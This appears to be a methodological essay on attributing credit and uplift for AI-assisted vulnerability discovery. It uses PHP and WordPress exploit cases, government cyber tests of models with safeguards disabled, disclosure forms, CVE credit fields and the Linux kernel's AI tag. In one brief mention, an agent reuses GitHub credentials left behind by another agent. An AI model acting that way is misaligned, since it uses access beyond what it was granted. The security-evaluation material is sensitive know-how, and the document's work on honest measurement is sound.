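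The claim about attackers also needs narrower wording. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that the first known attempts came on October 17, more than two months after Calif's report. So the researchers can say they were ahead of every known attack, a claim that a single dated log of an earlier attack could disprove. They can't know that they were ahead of every attacker, because people who hold a good exploit often keep quiet about it. According to Calif, two commercial vendors developed exploits after Esser's find in 2004 and never made them public.

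### Severity and its limits

The 70% figure is an estimate of the share of websites that run PHP, and it doesn't measure how many of those sites an attacker could take over. For the out-of-memory flaw, the PHP Foundation reported a full demonstration of remote code execution with default settings on one common server setup, but on another it worked only through certain application code. For the stale-state flaw, the Foundation listed a crash as confirmed and attributed the demonstration of remote code execution to the reporter. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

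Wiz's announcement handles part of this well, with a table that separates what an attacker could achieve with each bug from what Wiz demonstrated. Wiz used the out-of-memory flaw to take control of sites running WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used website systems, and the stale-state flaw to do the same on Drupal and WordPress. Readers can check each of these results, and can see that the post's phrase "every affected website in immediate risk" claims more than the five demonstrations showed.

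The post also describes the attack as "exceptionally complex" and, a few lines earlier, as possible "in some cases fairly easily". Both can be true if the exploit is hard to build but easy to use once built. A severity claim should specify whether it refers to the difficulty of building the exploit, which matters for judging the AI's skill, or the difficulty of using it, which matters for deciding how fast to patch.

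A week after the release, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*, a follow-up by Wiz, that none of the attacks they had observed had succeeded. They also knew of no public exploit that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target. The warnings could still have been right, since some of Wiz's partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets, and many site owners had patched or gone offline. But "critical" described what skilled teams had demonstrated on chosen targets, and no known wave of attacks had yet confirmed it.

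### The decisive step, or the end of unfinished work

The case that AI supplied the decisive step rests mostly on timing. PHP's own developers had known about the out-of-memory problem for about two years without finding a route to remote code execution. Calif found one within days, and two other teams using AI reported the same root cause or further routes by August 24. Tzadik and colleagues described the exploit as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and wrote that AI models let them build and adapt working exploits for several applications "in hours". Three successes in two weeks, after so long without any, are hard to attribute to luck.

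The alternative is that AI helped to finish known work that had lacked staff and priority. By the Foundation's account, a small group of developers had too many other responsibilities and put bugs with proven effects first. They did not spend the two years on failed attempts. The Tom's Hardware phrase "stumped human developers" suggests they tried harder than the Foundation describes. In the summer of 2026, skilled attackers suddenly began looking for exactly this kind of flaw in PHP, and some of them might have found it with older tools. Esser and the two commercial vendors had exploited the 2004 flaw long before language models existed.

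Calif's own account fits this second reading better. The firm had not expected to find anything critical, because it believed that every lab had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. It wrote that it succeeded after "asking the right questions" in light of Esser's earlier findings. Constantin adds that the firm used only generally available models without special tooling, and thought that knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

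The Claude Mythos scan is weaker evidence for the same point. The Foundation dates the first report of remote code execution to August, after that scan, so a strong model had probably gone over the code without finding the route. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have been better at this task, or the scan may have been shallow. Separating the model's contribution from that of Calif's questions would require running GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

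The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different stages. People noticed the weakness in 2024 and could have fixed it without seeing an exploit. If the security team had been larger or had decided faster, Calif might have had nothing to report. Calif and the model then proved that the weakness led to remote code execution, which settled the argument about severity. There is good evidence that both contributed to that stage. The model probably saved a good deal of time, especially in adapting the exploit to different targets. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that these researchers could not have done it without AI, because nobody tried the same work with the same people and no model.

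### What is still unknown about the model's share

Calif's account of the discovery uses "we" throughout and doesn't separate the researchers' work from the model's. Either a researcher or the model may have proposed the route that worked. The published history also doesn't show how many attempts failed first or how much of the exploit code people had to write or repair. The 2004 advisory and the 2020 bug report were both public, so the model may have been trained on them, in which case it was partly drawing on older human work. Records made during the audit could resolve most of these questions.

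Sources differ on how to describe the reports from OpenAI and Wiz. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the two companies had "later verified" Calif's find, whereas the Foundation called OpenAI's report independent and OpenAI used the same word for Wiz's. Either kind of report adds evidence that the flaw exists, but an independent find also shows that others with similar tools can reach it, which bears on the uplift claim.

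OpenAI's independence is harder to establish, because it had invited Calif into the program and its report came on the same day. The two may well have worked separately, but a checkable claim would state what OpenAI knew about Calif's audit when it found the root cause, and which model it used.

More basic information is also missing for the stale-state flaw. The Foundation's history covers the out-of-memory problem and doesn't identify who first noticed the stale-state flaw, or when. Calif's write-up credits both flaws to Calif, OpenAI and Wiz together. That may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from it which team, let alone which model, did what.

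### Who paid, and who benefits from the credit

OpenAI funded Calif's audit, according to Constantin. It also makes the model that Calif used, reported the same root cause itself, and led the public announcement. On its page introducing the program, also called *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI names Calif as a partner for sorting reports, coordinating disclosure and looking for more vulnerabilities. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. It sells AI for that purpose and has committed $1 billion to subsidized access for defenders with few resources.

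None of this makes the claim false, and without the money the flaw might still be in PHP. But a reader who knows only that "a security firm" found the flaw will assume that the firm's account of the model is independent.

Every other party also had something to gain. Wiz used its parent company's model and its own tool, and its announcement recommends Wiz products before describing the vulnerabilities. In its post, the PHP Foundation asks for support from organizations that depend on PHP, and attributing the delayed fix to a staff shortage strengthens that request. Calif sells human expertise, so it benefits from the conclusion that history mattered more than the model.

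Statements against the speaker's own interest, such as the Foundation's admission of a structural failure, deserve extra weight. Calif's remark about the model is a mixed case because it suits the firm's own business but undercuts the sponsor's message. On balance, the remark is more believable than praise for the model would have been.

A statement of interests can be short, but it should cover who paid for the work, who makes the AI, whether anyone received free or early access, and who wrote or approved the announcement. It should appear next to the claim, since most people who read a headline will never open a separate disclosure page.

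### A version that could be false

For the out-of-memory flaw, the published accounts support something like this:

> Between July 30 and August 11, 2026, researchers at Calif using GPT-5.6 Sol showed that an out-of-memory fault in PHP allows remote code execution. They drew their questions from Stefan Esser's earlier research. A PHP developer had seen signs of the fault in 2024, but PHP's developers knew of no way to use it for remote code execution. Nobody has measured how long the same team would have needed without the model. OpenAI, which sells access to the model, funded the audit.

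Nearly every sentence here could turn out to be wrong. Calif's logs might show that the team had the route before it opened the model, or someone might produce a 2025 email describing the route to PHP's developers. The claim for the stale-state flaw would be shorter: researchers at Wiz, using Wiz Atlas, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, demonstrated remote code execution on Drupal and WordPress. It should leave out who noticed the flaw until one of the teams publishes a dated record.

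Journalists can shorten a paragraph like that to a headline. "Researchers using AI turn known PHP bug into server takeover" names the actor, the stage and the earlier human work in ten words.

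## Describing the model, the scaffold and the run

The suggested wording for the PHP flaw names GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model's name leaves out most of the setup. The same model can run with or without its safeguards, alone or in a team of agents, for ten minutes or ten hours. Anyone who wants to repeat the work or judge whether it would succeed on other software needs to know which setup the researchers used.

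The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, published Mikaël Barbero's post *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* in 2026. Barbero argues that an agent's polished report is only a summary of its work, and that maintainers should ask first for the prompt. Barbero lists eight items to ask for: the prompt, the model's name and version, how much context the model received, which version of the code it examined, which tools it could use, whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning, how many runs and retries the finding took, and the generated report.

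The prompt is evidence for the contribution claim, because it shows whether someone asked the agent to audit a whole library or to look at one suspicious function. Barbero goes a little too far in calling it "the new reproduction step", since the same prompt may produce a different answer tomorrow, whereas a test file that crashes a program will usually crash it for everyone. Maintainers still need the test file to settle the existence claim, and Barbero agrees that reproduction steps remain useful.

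The list was meant for maintainers sorting through reports. For assessing uplift, it lacks items for access tier and safeguards, the reasoning setting, the scaffold beyond its tools, the number of agents working at once, instructions a person gave after the first prompt, elapsed time, and cost. "Tools" could include internet access and "effort" could include money, but a reporter could fill in both items without mentioning internet access or money.

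### The model and the access to it

If a paper doesn't give the exact model version, readers may credit its result to a different system, or fail to repeat it and wrongly conclude that it was false. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models that they found at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 53 of them (73.6%), the description was too vague to identify the model, and in nine more it was partly too vague. None of these papers discussed the problem.

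Leaving out the model version can hide large differences in results. Evertz and colleagues tried the same set of attacks on two snapshots, or dated versions, of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.6% succeeded on one and 16.1% on the other. In a test of detecting hate speech, one GPT-4 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful posts and a later one caught 41%. These models are old and neither task was bug hunting, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over. Whatever the size of the effect, researchers can easily fix the omission by stating the version identifier and how and when they accessed the model.

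The access tier and safeguards matter because a special version of a model may do things that the public product refuses to do. "GPT-6.2 Astra" can mean at least three setups, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The public version has tighter safeguards for risky security work, and approved security users can get a more permissive one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a pre-release version with the safeguards off. A reader who doesn't know which version produced a result may overestimate what an ordinary criminal can do with the public one. A tester may also underestimate a model's abilities by mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill.

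Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much work they do on a problem before answering. Leaving this setting out of the report can hide an unfair comparison. A company that runs its new model at the highest setting and last year's model at the default will find an improvement even if the models are equally good.

### The scaffold and the working conditions

If a claim doesn't describe the scaffold, readers will credit the model with what the software around it did. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked AI models by the threat they pose, but a headline in The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, suggests that inexpensive software can undo such a ranking. A firm that wants to keep its scaffold private can still describe what the agents did, how they checked one another, and whether anyone had tuned the software to the target.

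A list of tools shows whether the model spotted a flaw by reading code or a fuzzer produced the crash. Internet access deserves its own entry, because an agent that can search the web may look up an answer that it appears to have worked out. The entry should also state what enforced any limit on access, since asking a model not to go online is a much weaker control than disconnecting the machine.

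Work left over from earlier runs can mislead in a similar way. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using a different model's progress on the same target. CyberScoop reported that, in an outside test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub credentials that another agent had left behind. If nobody resets the machines between runs, the second run will look faster than it was. Barbero's list should therefore also include whether each run started clean.

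The prompt matters because it can contain a good deal of human expertise and because small changes in wording can change the results. Evertz and colleagues found that 23 of the 72 papers used, or probably used, a single fixed prompt for every model or a prompt with too little detail for the task. Publishing a prompt may help attackers, but researchers can usually at least describe its contents.

A report should identify the version of the code tested by its release number or, better, by the exact commit. This helps researchers avoid announcing a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed or never released. Outsiders also need the version to repeat the work.

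Hints are anything that narrowed the search, such as a file name, an earlier crash or simply being told that a flaw exists. If a claim omits them, the AI gets credit for searching that a person did. Barbero's item on context covers part of this, because a person who pastes in the one faulty function has already done the hard part of the search. With early models, researchers had to choose which code to supply because the models could read so little. Evertz and colleagues calculated that about half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens (pieces of text, often short words). Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model that could read no more than that. Current models can read far more, but someone or something still has to choose where they start.

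Starting access makes a network attack easier, as a hint would. When the AI Security Institute had AI agents attack a test copy of its own research platform, it stated that the attacker began with a researcher's access to a developer's machine. Readers could see from this that the exercise did not test whether an agent could get in from outside.

If a report omits the number of agents and runs, readers can mistake the work of several agents for that of one, or a lucky attempt for a reliable method. The AI Security Institute reported both the number of runs and the token budgets when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute also reported that some other models had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million,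 which lets readers see which comparisons rest on few runs.

Four agents can do forty hours of machine work in ten hours of elapsed time. A paper that reports elapsed time should also give the number of agents and state whether the time includes setup, waiting and human checking.

### An audit of the wp2shell report

On July 17, 2026, WordPress fixed two flaws that together let a stranger take over a standard WordPress site. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, had found them with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The attack, called wp2shell, is unrelated to PHP2Shell. Three days after the fix, Kues described the work in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), disclosing much more about the run than Calif did about its work on PHP.

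Kues adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published after its model solved the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory. He gave the model the WordPress source code and let it use up to four agents at a time for at least six hours. The model found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a site's database queries. Kues doubted this, so he set up a fresh site and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which took a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to remote code execution. About four hours later, the model had a complete attack.

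| Item | What Kues disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Snapshot and dates of use |
| Access and safeguards | A $200 subscription | Any special access for security work, any refusals |
| Reasoning setting | "Ultra" | What that setting changes |
| Scaffold | The prompt's rules for managing agents | The program that ran the agents |
| Tools and internet | A folder for downloading related software, a ban on other internet use | Whether anything enforced the ban |
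| Prompt | The full first prompt | The exact wording of later requests |
| Code version | The latest stable release, without its version history | The release number |
| Hints | Visible in the prompt | Nothing obvious |
| Agents and runs | At most four agents at once | The number of runs, including any on other software |
| Elapsed time | Just over ten hours | Start and stop times |
| Cost | About $25 | Token counts, human hours |

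Some of these gaps are small. The release, for example, was presumably 7.0 or 7.0.1, since version 7.0.2 contained the fix. Missing information about safeguards matters more. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol allowed fairly broad use for security work and that Anthropic's Fable 5 did not. If the same prompt failed on Fable 5, the cause might be its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

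The biggest hint is in the opening lines of the prompt, where Kues told the model that the code contained a vulnerability leading to remote code execution without a login. He apparently knew of no such flaw, since he doubted the first result. The statement didn't say where the flaw was, but it ruled out the answer "there is nothing here", and he also told the model to keep going when its approaches failed. The run is therefore good evidence of what the model can do when pushed to find something, but weaker evidence that it would report a flaw in a routine review, where nobody has told it that one exists.

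Kues also listed about a dozen areas to explore, two of which, built-in routes and caching, mattered in the final attack. Most experienced testers would probably write a similar list for any web application, so the list was a mild hint. But a novice might not have written one, and it counts as part of the human contribution.

The later request is harder to assess. Kues had asked for a complete attack from the start, and the model may have been about to continue by itself when he stepped in, or it may have been ready to stop at the SQL injection. The transcript would show what the model was doing when he returned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes "the entire automated process" as taking just over ten hours, which obscures that a person checked the first finding and asked for more. By Kues's account, he supplied no technical idea at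 that point, so the model still deserves credit for working out the escalation. But the run does not support a claim that the model went from source code to takeover without human involvement.

Before Kues published the details, two other teams, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the full attack. This strongly supports the existence claim but does not bear on contribution or uplift. WordPress had already released its fix, so anyone could compare the old and new code to see where the flaws were. One could test the contribution claim by running his prompt several times on the old release, with the same model and no internet connection.

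### What the $25 covers

Kues used half of a week's allowance on a plan that costs $200 a month. Half a week comes to about $23 if the yearly price of $2,400 is spread over 52 weeks, or $25 if a month is counted as four weeks. The difference is harmless, but both figures are shares of a flat monthly fee, and a newcomer who wanted to repeat the work this way would have to pay the full $200.

Companies that build AI into their own products usually pay by the token. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's metered price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Falcon Internet, a technology vendor. Kues gave no token counts, so readers can't calculate what his run would have cost at these rates.

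An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. Agents reread the same code many times, which adds to their input. A run with 100 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens would cost $400 + $100 = $500. Providers often charge less for input that the model has recently read, and for GPT-6 Astra the discount is 90%. If the same discount applied here to nine tenths of the input, the bill would fall to $176. A company could truthfully quote the subscription share or either metered figure for the same run.

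The $25 also leaves out the researcher's time. Kues had to spend the next day working out how the attack worked and writing a report that WordPress's developers could understand. He wrote that understanding the second stage took him much longer than the model had taken to write it. At an assumed $100 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $800, 32 times the stated cost of the model.

Kues also doesn't mention any earlier attempts. He introduces the prompt as the one he "landed on", which suggests earlier drafts, though he may never have run them. If he did, or if he tried other software first, those failures should be counted as part of what it took to get this result.

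The title of his post compares the $25 with the $500,000 that brokers pay for such an exploit. This ratio of 20,000 to one doesn't measure uplift, because the brokers' price reflects how much buyers want a rare attack, and a person who found one in an afternoon could charge the same. A useful cost statement would give token counts, the price and payment method, and the hours people worked. Token counts are especially valuable because they remain useful after prices change.

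### Flaws the model may already know

Contamination occurs when a model recalls a known flaw from its training data, or looks it up during the run, and the result is mistaken for a discovery. For wp2shell the risk was fairly low, since the flaws were unpatched and no public description of them is known. Kues still removed the version history and told the model not to compare the code with a patched version. His reason was that models waste effort hunting for clues in old changes, though Infosecurity Magazine presents this as a measure against cheating. He was worried about a different kind of cheating, in which a model picks an unlikely configuration or invents conditions that no attacker could create, so he required an attack on a typical installation.

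Contamination is a much bigger problem for tests that use known flaws. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and judged that 20 had test data in the training data and another 27 probably did. To measure the effect, they trained a small model to detect vulnerabilities and included 20% of the test answers in its training data. This raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

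*GPT-6 Astra*, a post by the consultancy noze, lists the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, as 100%. On a version limited to June to August 2026, the score was 39%. Memory of older flaws could explain part of the difference, but the recent tasks may also be harder. The 39% is the better guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar software.

The best control for memory is to test only on flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. If too few such flaws exist, researchers can compare results from before and after the cutoff, as long as they check that the newer tasks are about equally hard. They can also test memory directly by asking the model to complete known text. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from a well-known collection of real vulnerabilities. None of the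 models completed any of them, even approximately. This suggests that the models had not memorized the collection, though a model might remember that a function was faulty without being able to recite it.

To keep the model from looking up the answer, researchers should disconnect the machine from the internet or allow only listed sites, log every request, and delete version histories and release notes that postdate the tested code. Researchers who claim a new discovery should also give the date of the run and describe any search for earlier public discussion of it. In the PHP case, such a search would have found the 2004 advisory and the 2020 bug report.

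These controls also limit who can check the wp2shell claim later. Models trained after July 2026 may have Kues's explanation of the attack in their training data, so their success with his prompt would be weak evidence for the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol can still be used for a fair test as long as OpenAI offers the same snapshot.

### Stating conditions that qualify a result

The AI Security Institute set a good example in December 2026 when it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had planted no route for an attacker to find. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect public use. It states this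 condition, the most important one, in the two-sentence abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Thesis9 also reports that automated security controls were running but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. Internet access was off. The institute disclosed that one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, and said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Without that caveat, a reader could take the older model's failures as proof that it lacked the ability.

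The institute reported the median success as well as the fastest. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The headline uses the fastest of twelve runs, but Constantin could include the median in the article because the institute published it. Kues's ten hours and $25 come from a single success, so nobody can tell whether they are typical.

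The institute disclosed that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a company's systems than about getting into them from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

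## Recording what the people did and what the AI did

A complete description of the model and its settings doesn't show who did what during the work. Readers know how Kues steered the wp2shell run only because he chose to write a detailed post. Science has a standard vocabulary for dividing credit among people, and journals have added rules for AI. In security, there are only a few optional fields, though until recently the Linux kernel also had a tag.

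### How science divides the credit

A list of authors shows who worked on a paper but not what each person did. The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) was designed to fill this gap. It became an American national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, published by the standards organization that looks after it. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines 14 roles:

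- Conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation cover the research itself, from setting its goals to checking that the results can be reproduced.
- Software, data curation and visualization cover the programs, data and figures.
- Funding acquisition, resources, project administration and supervision cover support and management.
- Two writing roles separate the first draft from later revision.

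CRediT doesn't determine who counts as an author, because authorship also carries responsibility. In January 2026, ICMJE, the medical editors' committee, added a section on AI to its recommendations. As Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains, AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The rule would exclude even a model that had done every calculation in a paper, so readers can't tell from the author list how much the AI did.

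*Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compared major publishers' rules on disclosing AI use and found that they mostly agree on what to disclose. Authors must report significant AI use but can usually leave out spelling and grammar correction. The publishers disagree on where the disclosure goes. Springer Nature wants it in the methods section, Elsevier in a separate declaration before the references, and *Science* in the acknowledgments and the cover letter to the editor.

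Van-Lane and colleagues also describe a voluntary form called the Model Influence Statement. Authors first accept sole responsibility for the work, then state whether they used any AI models. They sign the statement even if they used none. For each model, they give the name, developer, version and license, and describe what it did, using CRediT roles or their own words. They can also include the most important prompts.

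Authors may answer "unknown" anywhere on the form. They often can't find out what data a commercial model was trained on, for example, and Van-Lane and colleagues argue that demanding this information would lead people to invent it or ignore the form. "Unknown" would be useful in security too, and would have been better than saying nothing about who first discovered the second PHP flaw, which is unclear. But a firm that deleted its logs and a firm that never looked at them could both write "unknown". A security form should therefore distinguish between what nobody can find out, what the team failed to record, and what the team knows but must keep private during an embargo.

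Under the form's instructions, reviewers should not treat a statement, or the lack of one, as a sign of a paper's quality. That rule is sensible for a voluntary form, since reviewers would otherwise penalize honest authors for filling it in, but it would be a poor rule for uplift claims. A paper about stars can be right whatever the AI did, but a company that announces an AI discovery is making a claim about how much the AI contributed, and readers should trust that claim less if the company doesn't describe the contribution.

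*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a tool for writing disclosure statements, recommends neutral wording to reduce shame or fear about admitting AI use. A company selling an AI bug finder is instead tempted to leave out the people's work. A disclosure form for security research therefore needs to cover human work at least as carefully as AI work. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) sorts the contents of disclosures in computer science papers into categories. Two of them would help here: tasks for which the authors did not use AI, and the authors' own contributions or checks.

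### Roles in security work

Most CRediT roles have a close equivalent in security. The table shows a proposed mapping and the nearest type of credit in a CVE record, using the definitions in lmodel's *Enum*, an unofficial rendering of the CVE format.

| CRediT role | Equivalent in security | Nearest CVE credit |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Choosing the target and the kind of flaw to look for | None |
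| Methodology | Designing the search, including prompts and scaffold | None |
| Investigation | Searching the code and noticing the weakness | Finder |
| Software | Writing the exploit or the fix | Remediation developer, for the fix only |
| Validation | Reproducing the flaw and judging its severity | Analyst |
| Supervision | Watching runs, giving hints, stopping and restarting | None |
| Project administration | Managing disclosure and the embargo | Coordinator |
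| Resources, funding acquisition | Providing model access, computing power or money | Sponsor |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the report | Reporter, for sending it |

A claim can name a person, a model or both in each row. People often help an AI most with the work in the three rows that have no CVE equivalent, by pointing it at promising software, telling it how to search and correcting it along the way.

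### What a CVE credit can express

A CVE record can include credits. Each credit has a name or description of up to 4,096 characters and an optional type, as lmodel shows. The type that best fits an AI is "tool", which covers "names of tools used in vulnerability discovery or identification".

Suppose a record credits a researcher as finder and Claude as tool. The researcher may have spotted the flaw and asked Claude for a second opinion, or Claude may have found it while running unattended. The record would look the same in both cases, and much like one that credits a fuzzer. If Claude had only built the exploit, it would not fit the definition of "tool".

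The format would also accept Claude as the finder. The medical editors' objection to AI authors wouldn't apply, because the person who sends the report can answer for it, so the finder doesn't have to. In the overnight case, listing Claude as finder and Ruiz as reporter and analyst would be more accurate than the usual credit, but it would still omit her prompts and her choice of target.

Naveen Sunkavally discovered a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ with Claude's assistance. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, quotes him as saying that he always uses Claude to take "a first pass at source code". Readers can learn from this that Claude did the early reading, but not whether Claude or Sunkavally first recognized the flaw.

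Many CVE records credit nobody. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 records published in a two-week window and found credits in 46.9% of them. None of the 570 records from GitHub, the 438 from Microsoft or the 416 from Linux had credits. The public advisories for 238 of the GitHub records named somebody, so GitHub often had the information. Syed also looked up 43 credited records in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's copy of the CVE catalogue, and the credits were missing from all 43.

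This is one person's measurement over two weeks, but Syed published the scripts and raw data, so others can check it. In a follow-up message, Syed accepted that an issuer who leaves an optional field empty is doing nothing wrong. A CVE record without an AI credit is therefore almost no evidence that people worked without AI, and a count of "tool" credits would mostly measure which issuers fill in the field.

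The rules are not changing to require more detail. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions under which leading AI companies can assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and have a human validate each finding, but the conditions don't require them to record what the AI did. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled discovery, which produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

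### The rise and fall of the Linux kernel's tag

Early in 2026, the Linux kernel's developers began asking contributors to label patches made with AI help. Contributors put a line called Assisted-by in the changelog, the message stored permanently with each change to the code. The line listed the AI tool, the model version and any specialized analysis tools.

The tag identified the model but not what it was used for. In a March 2026 message, *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*, a developer described a patch that contained no AI-generated code but whose description quoted concerns an AI had raised. The developer asked whether the tag should distinguish finding a possible problem from writing new code. That distinction matters more for a contribution claim than the model's name does.

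The developers instead made the tag less specific. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Tso, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes in *Documentation*, added that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret. These are fair points for someone reviewing a patch, who mainly needs to know whether the code is right, but the shorter tag made it impossible to tell from the history whether a better model had led to better patches.

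Ryabitsev (2026), in *coding-assistants*, suggested the version "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have helped more. It avoids advertising and records the stages where the AI took part. It doesn't show how much of each stage the AI did, but a contributor could write it in seconds, and Ryabitsev found it easy to teach an AI agent to add the labels.

Others wanted to drop the tag altogether. Jeff Layton argued, in a proposal that Pinchart (2026) answered in *Documentation*, that contributors followed the rule unevenly and that nobody had explained why the kernel was collecting the information. By October, about 10% of 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors had never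 heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it.

In September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still required the tag "Assisted-by: LLM". *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the change on October 15, but Linuxiac cautioned a day later that it was not yet final. By November 5, the documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

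The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. They should include the prompts if the code came from just a few, or a summary if the session was longer. If a tool found the problem that the patch fixes, the changelog should mention it. These disclosures are far more informative than the tag, but software can't easily search or count them.

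Details of how a patch was made may also be hard to find later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that the developers agreed these details can go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read that email when they assess the patches, but someone investigating a flaw five years later would start from the changelog and need to search the mailing list for the rest.

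The current Linux kernel documentation treats responsibility much as the medical editors do. It forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Only a human can add it, and that person takes full responsibility. The rules also require an AI-assisted bug report to state what could not be done, such as building the fix or reproducing the bug. This is a useful counterpart to "unknown" because it stops readers from assuming that a missing test succeeded.

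An uplift claim should be easier to document than an ordinary patch. Kernel contributors gained nothing from the tag and some may have feared extra scrutiny, whereas a company that advertises an AI discovery wants people to know about the AI. However, the company may prefer to omit the human help.

### A log of human interventions

An announcement can leave out human help without containing a false statement. Calif's *MAD Bugs*, part of the series Month of AI-Discovered Bugs, describes how the firm used Claude to find a 21-year-old flaw in PHP's `unserialize` function, which turns stored text back into program data. Calif's researchers chose a function with a long history of vulnerabilities. They gave Claude about 20 old security advisories and condensed them into a list of known kinds of bug for it to look for. They then had Claude examine a recent version of PHP, and "one finding stood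 out".

The AI may well have been the first to spot the flaw, as "AI-discovered" suggests. But people had already narrowed the search to one function and a set of bug types, and the last phrase implies that somebody picked this finding from several. Calif disclosed this preparation and published the resulting instructions for the model, so others can see how much human knowledge they contain. Without that account, a reader might think Claude had searched all of PHP unaided.

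An intervention log would record human help as it happens. Each entry should give the time, the person, what the AI had produced by then, what the person did, and why. The log should include target selection and preparation, even though they come before the first run. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka et al., 2026) suggests recording which AI outputs researchers accepted, rejected or modified, and a security log should do the same for candidate findings.

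The next table shows what such a log might look like for the invented weekend on Pixlark, the image library.

| Time | What the engineer did | What the agent had by then | What this contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 18:00 | Chose Pixlark because it opens files from strangers | Nothing | The target |
| Fri 21:10 | Rejected a reported overflow because other code checks the length | A false lead | Filtering |
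| Sat 09:30 | Typed "continue" after a run stopped overnight | Half an analysis of the color code | Persistence, no technical idea |
| Sat 14:00 | Suggested an image with two color profiles | The right function, but no way to reach the fault | The route to the flaw |
| Sun 11:00 | Opened the test image on a clean phone | A working test image | Verification |

With this log, the firm can truthfully claim that its agent noticed the flaw and built the test image. It can't claim that the agent proved on its own that the flaw was reachable, because the engineer supplied the idea on Saturday afternoon. A count of the five interventions would be a poor measure of human help, because the project might have ended without the Saturday hint, while the discovery would have been the same without the Sunday check.

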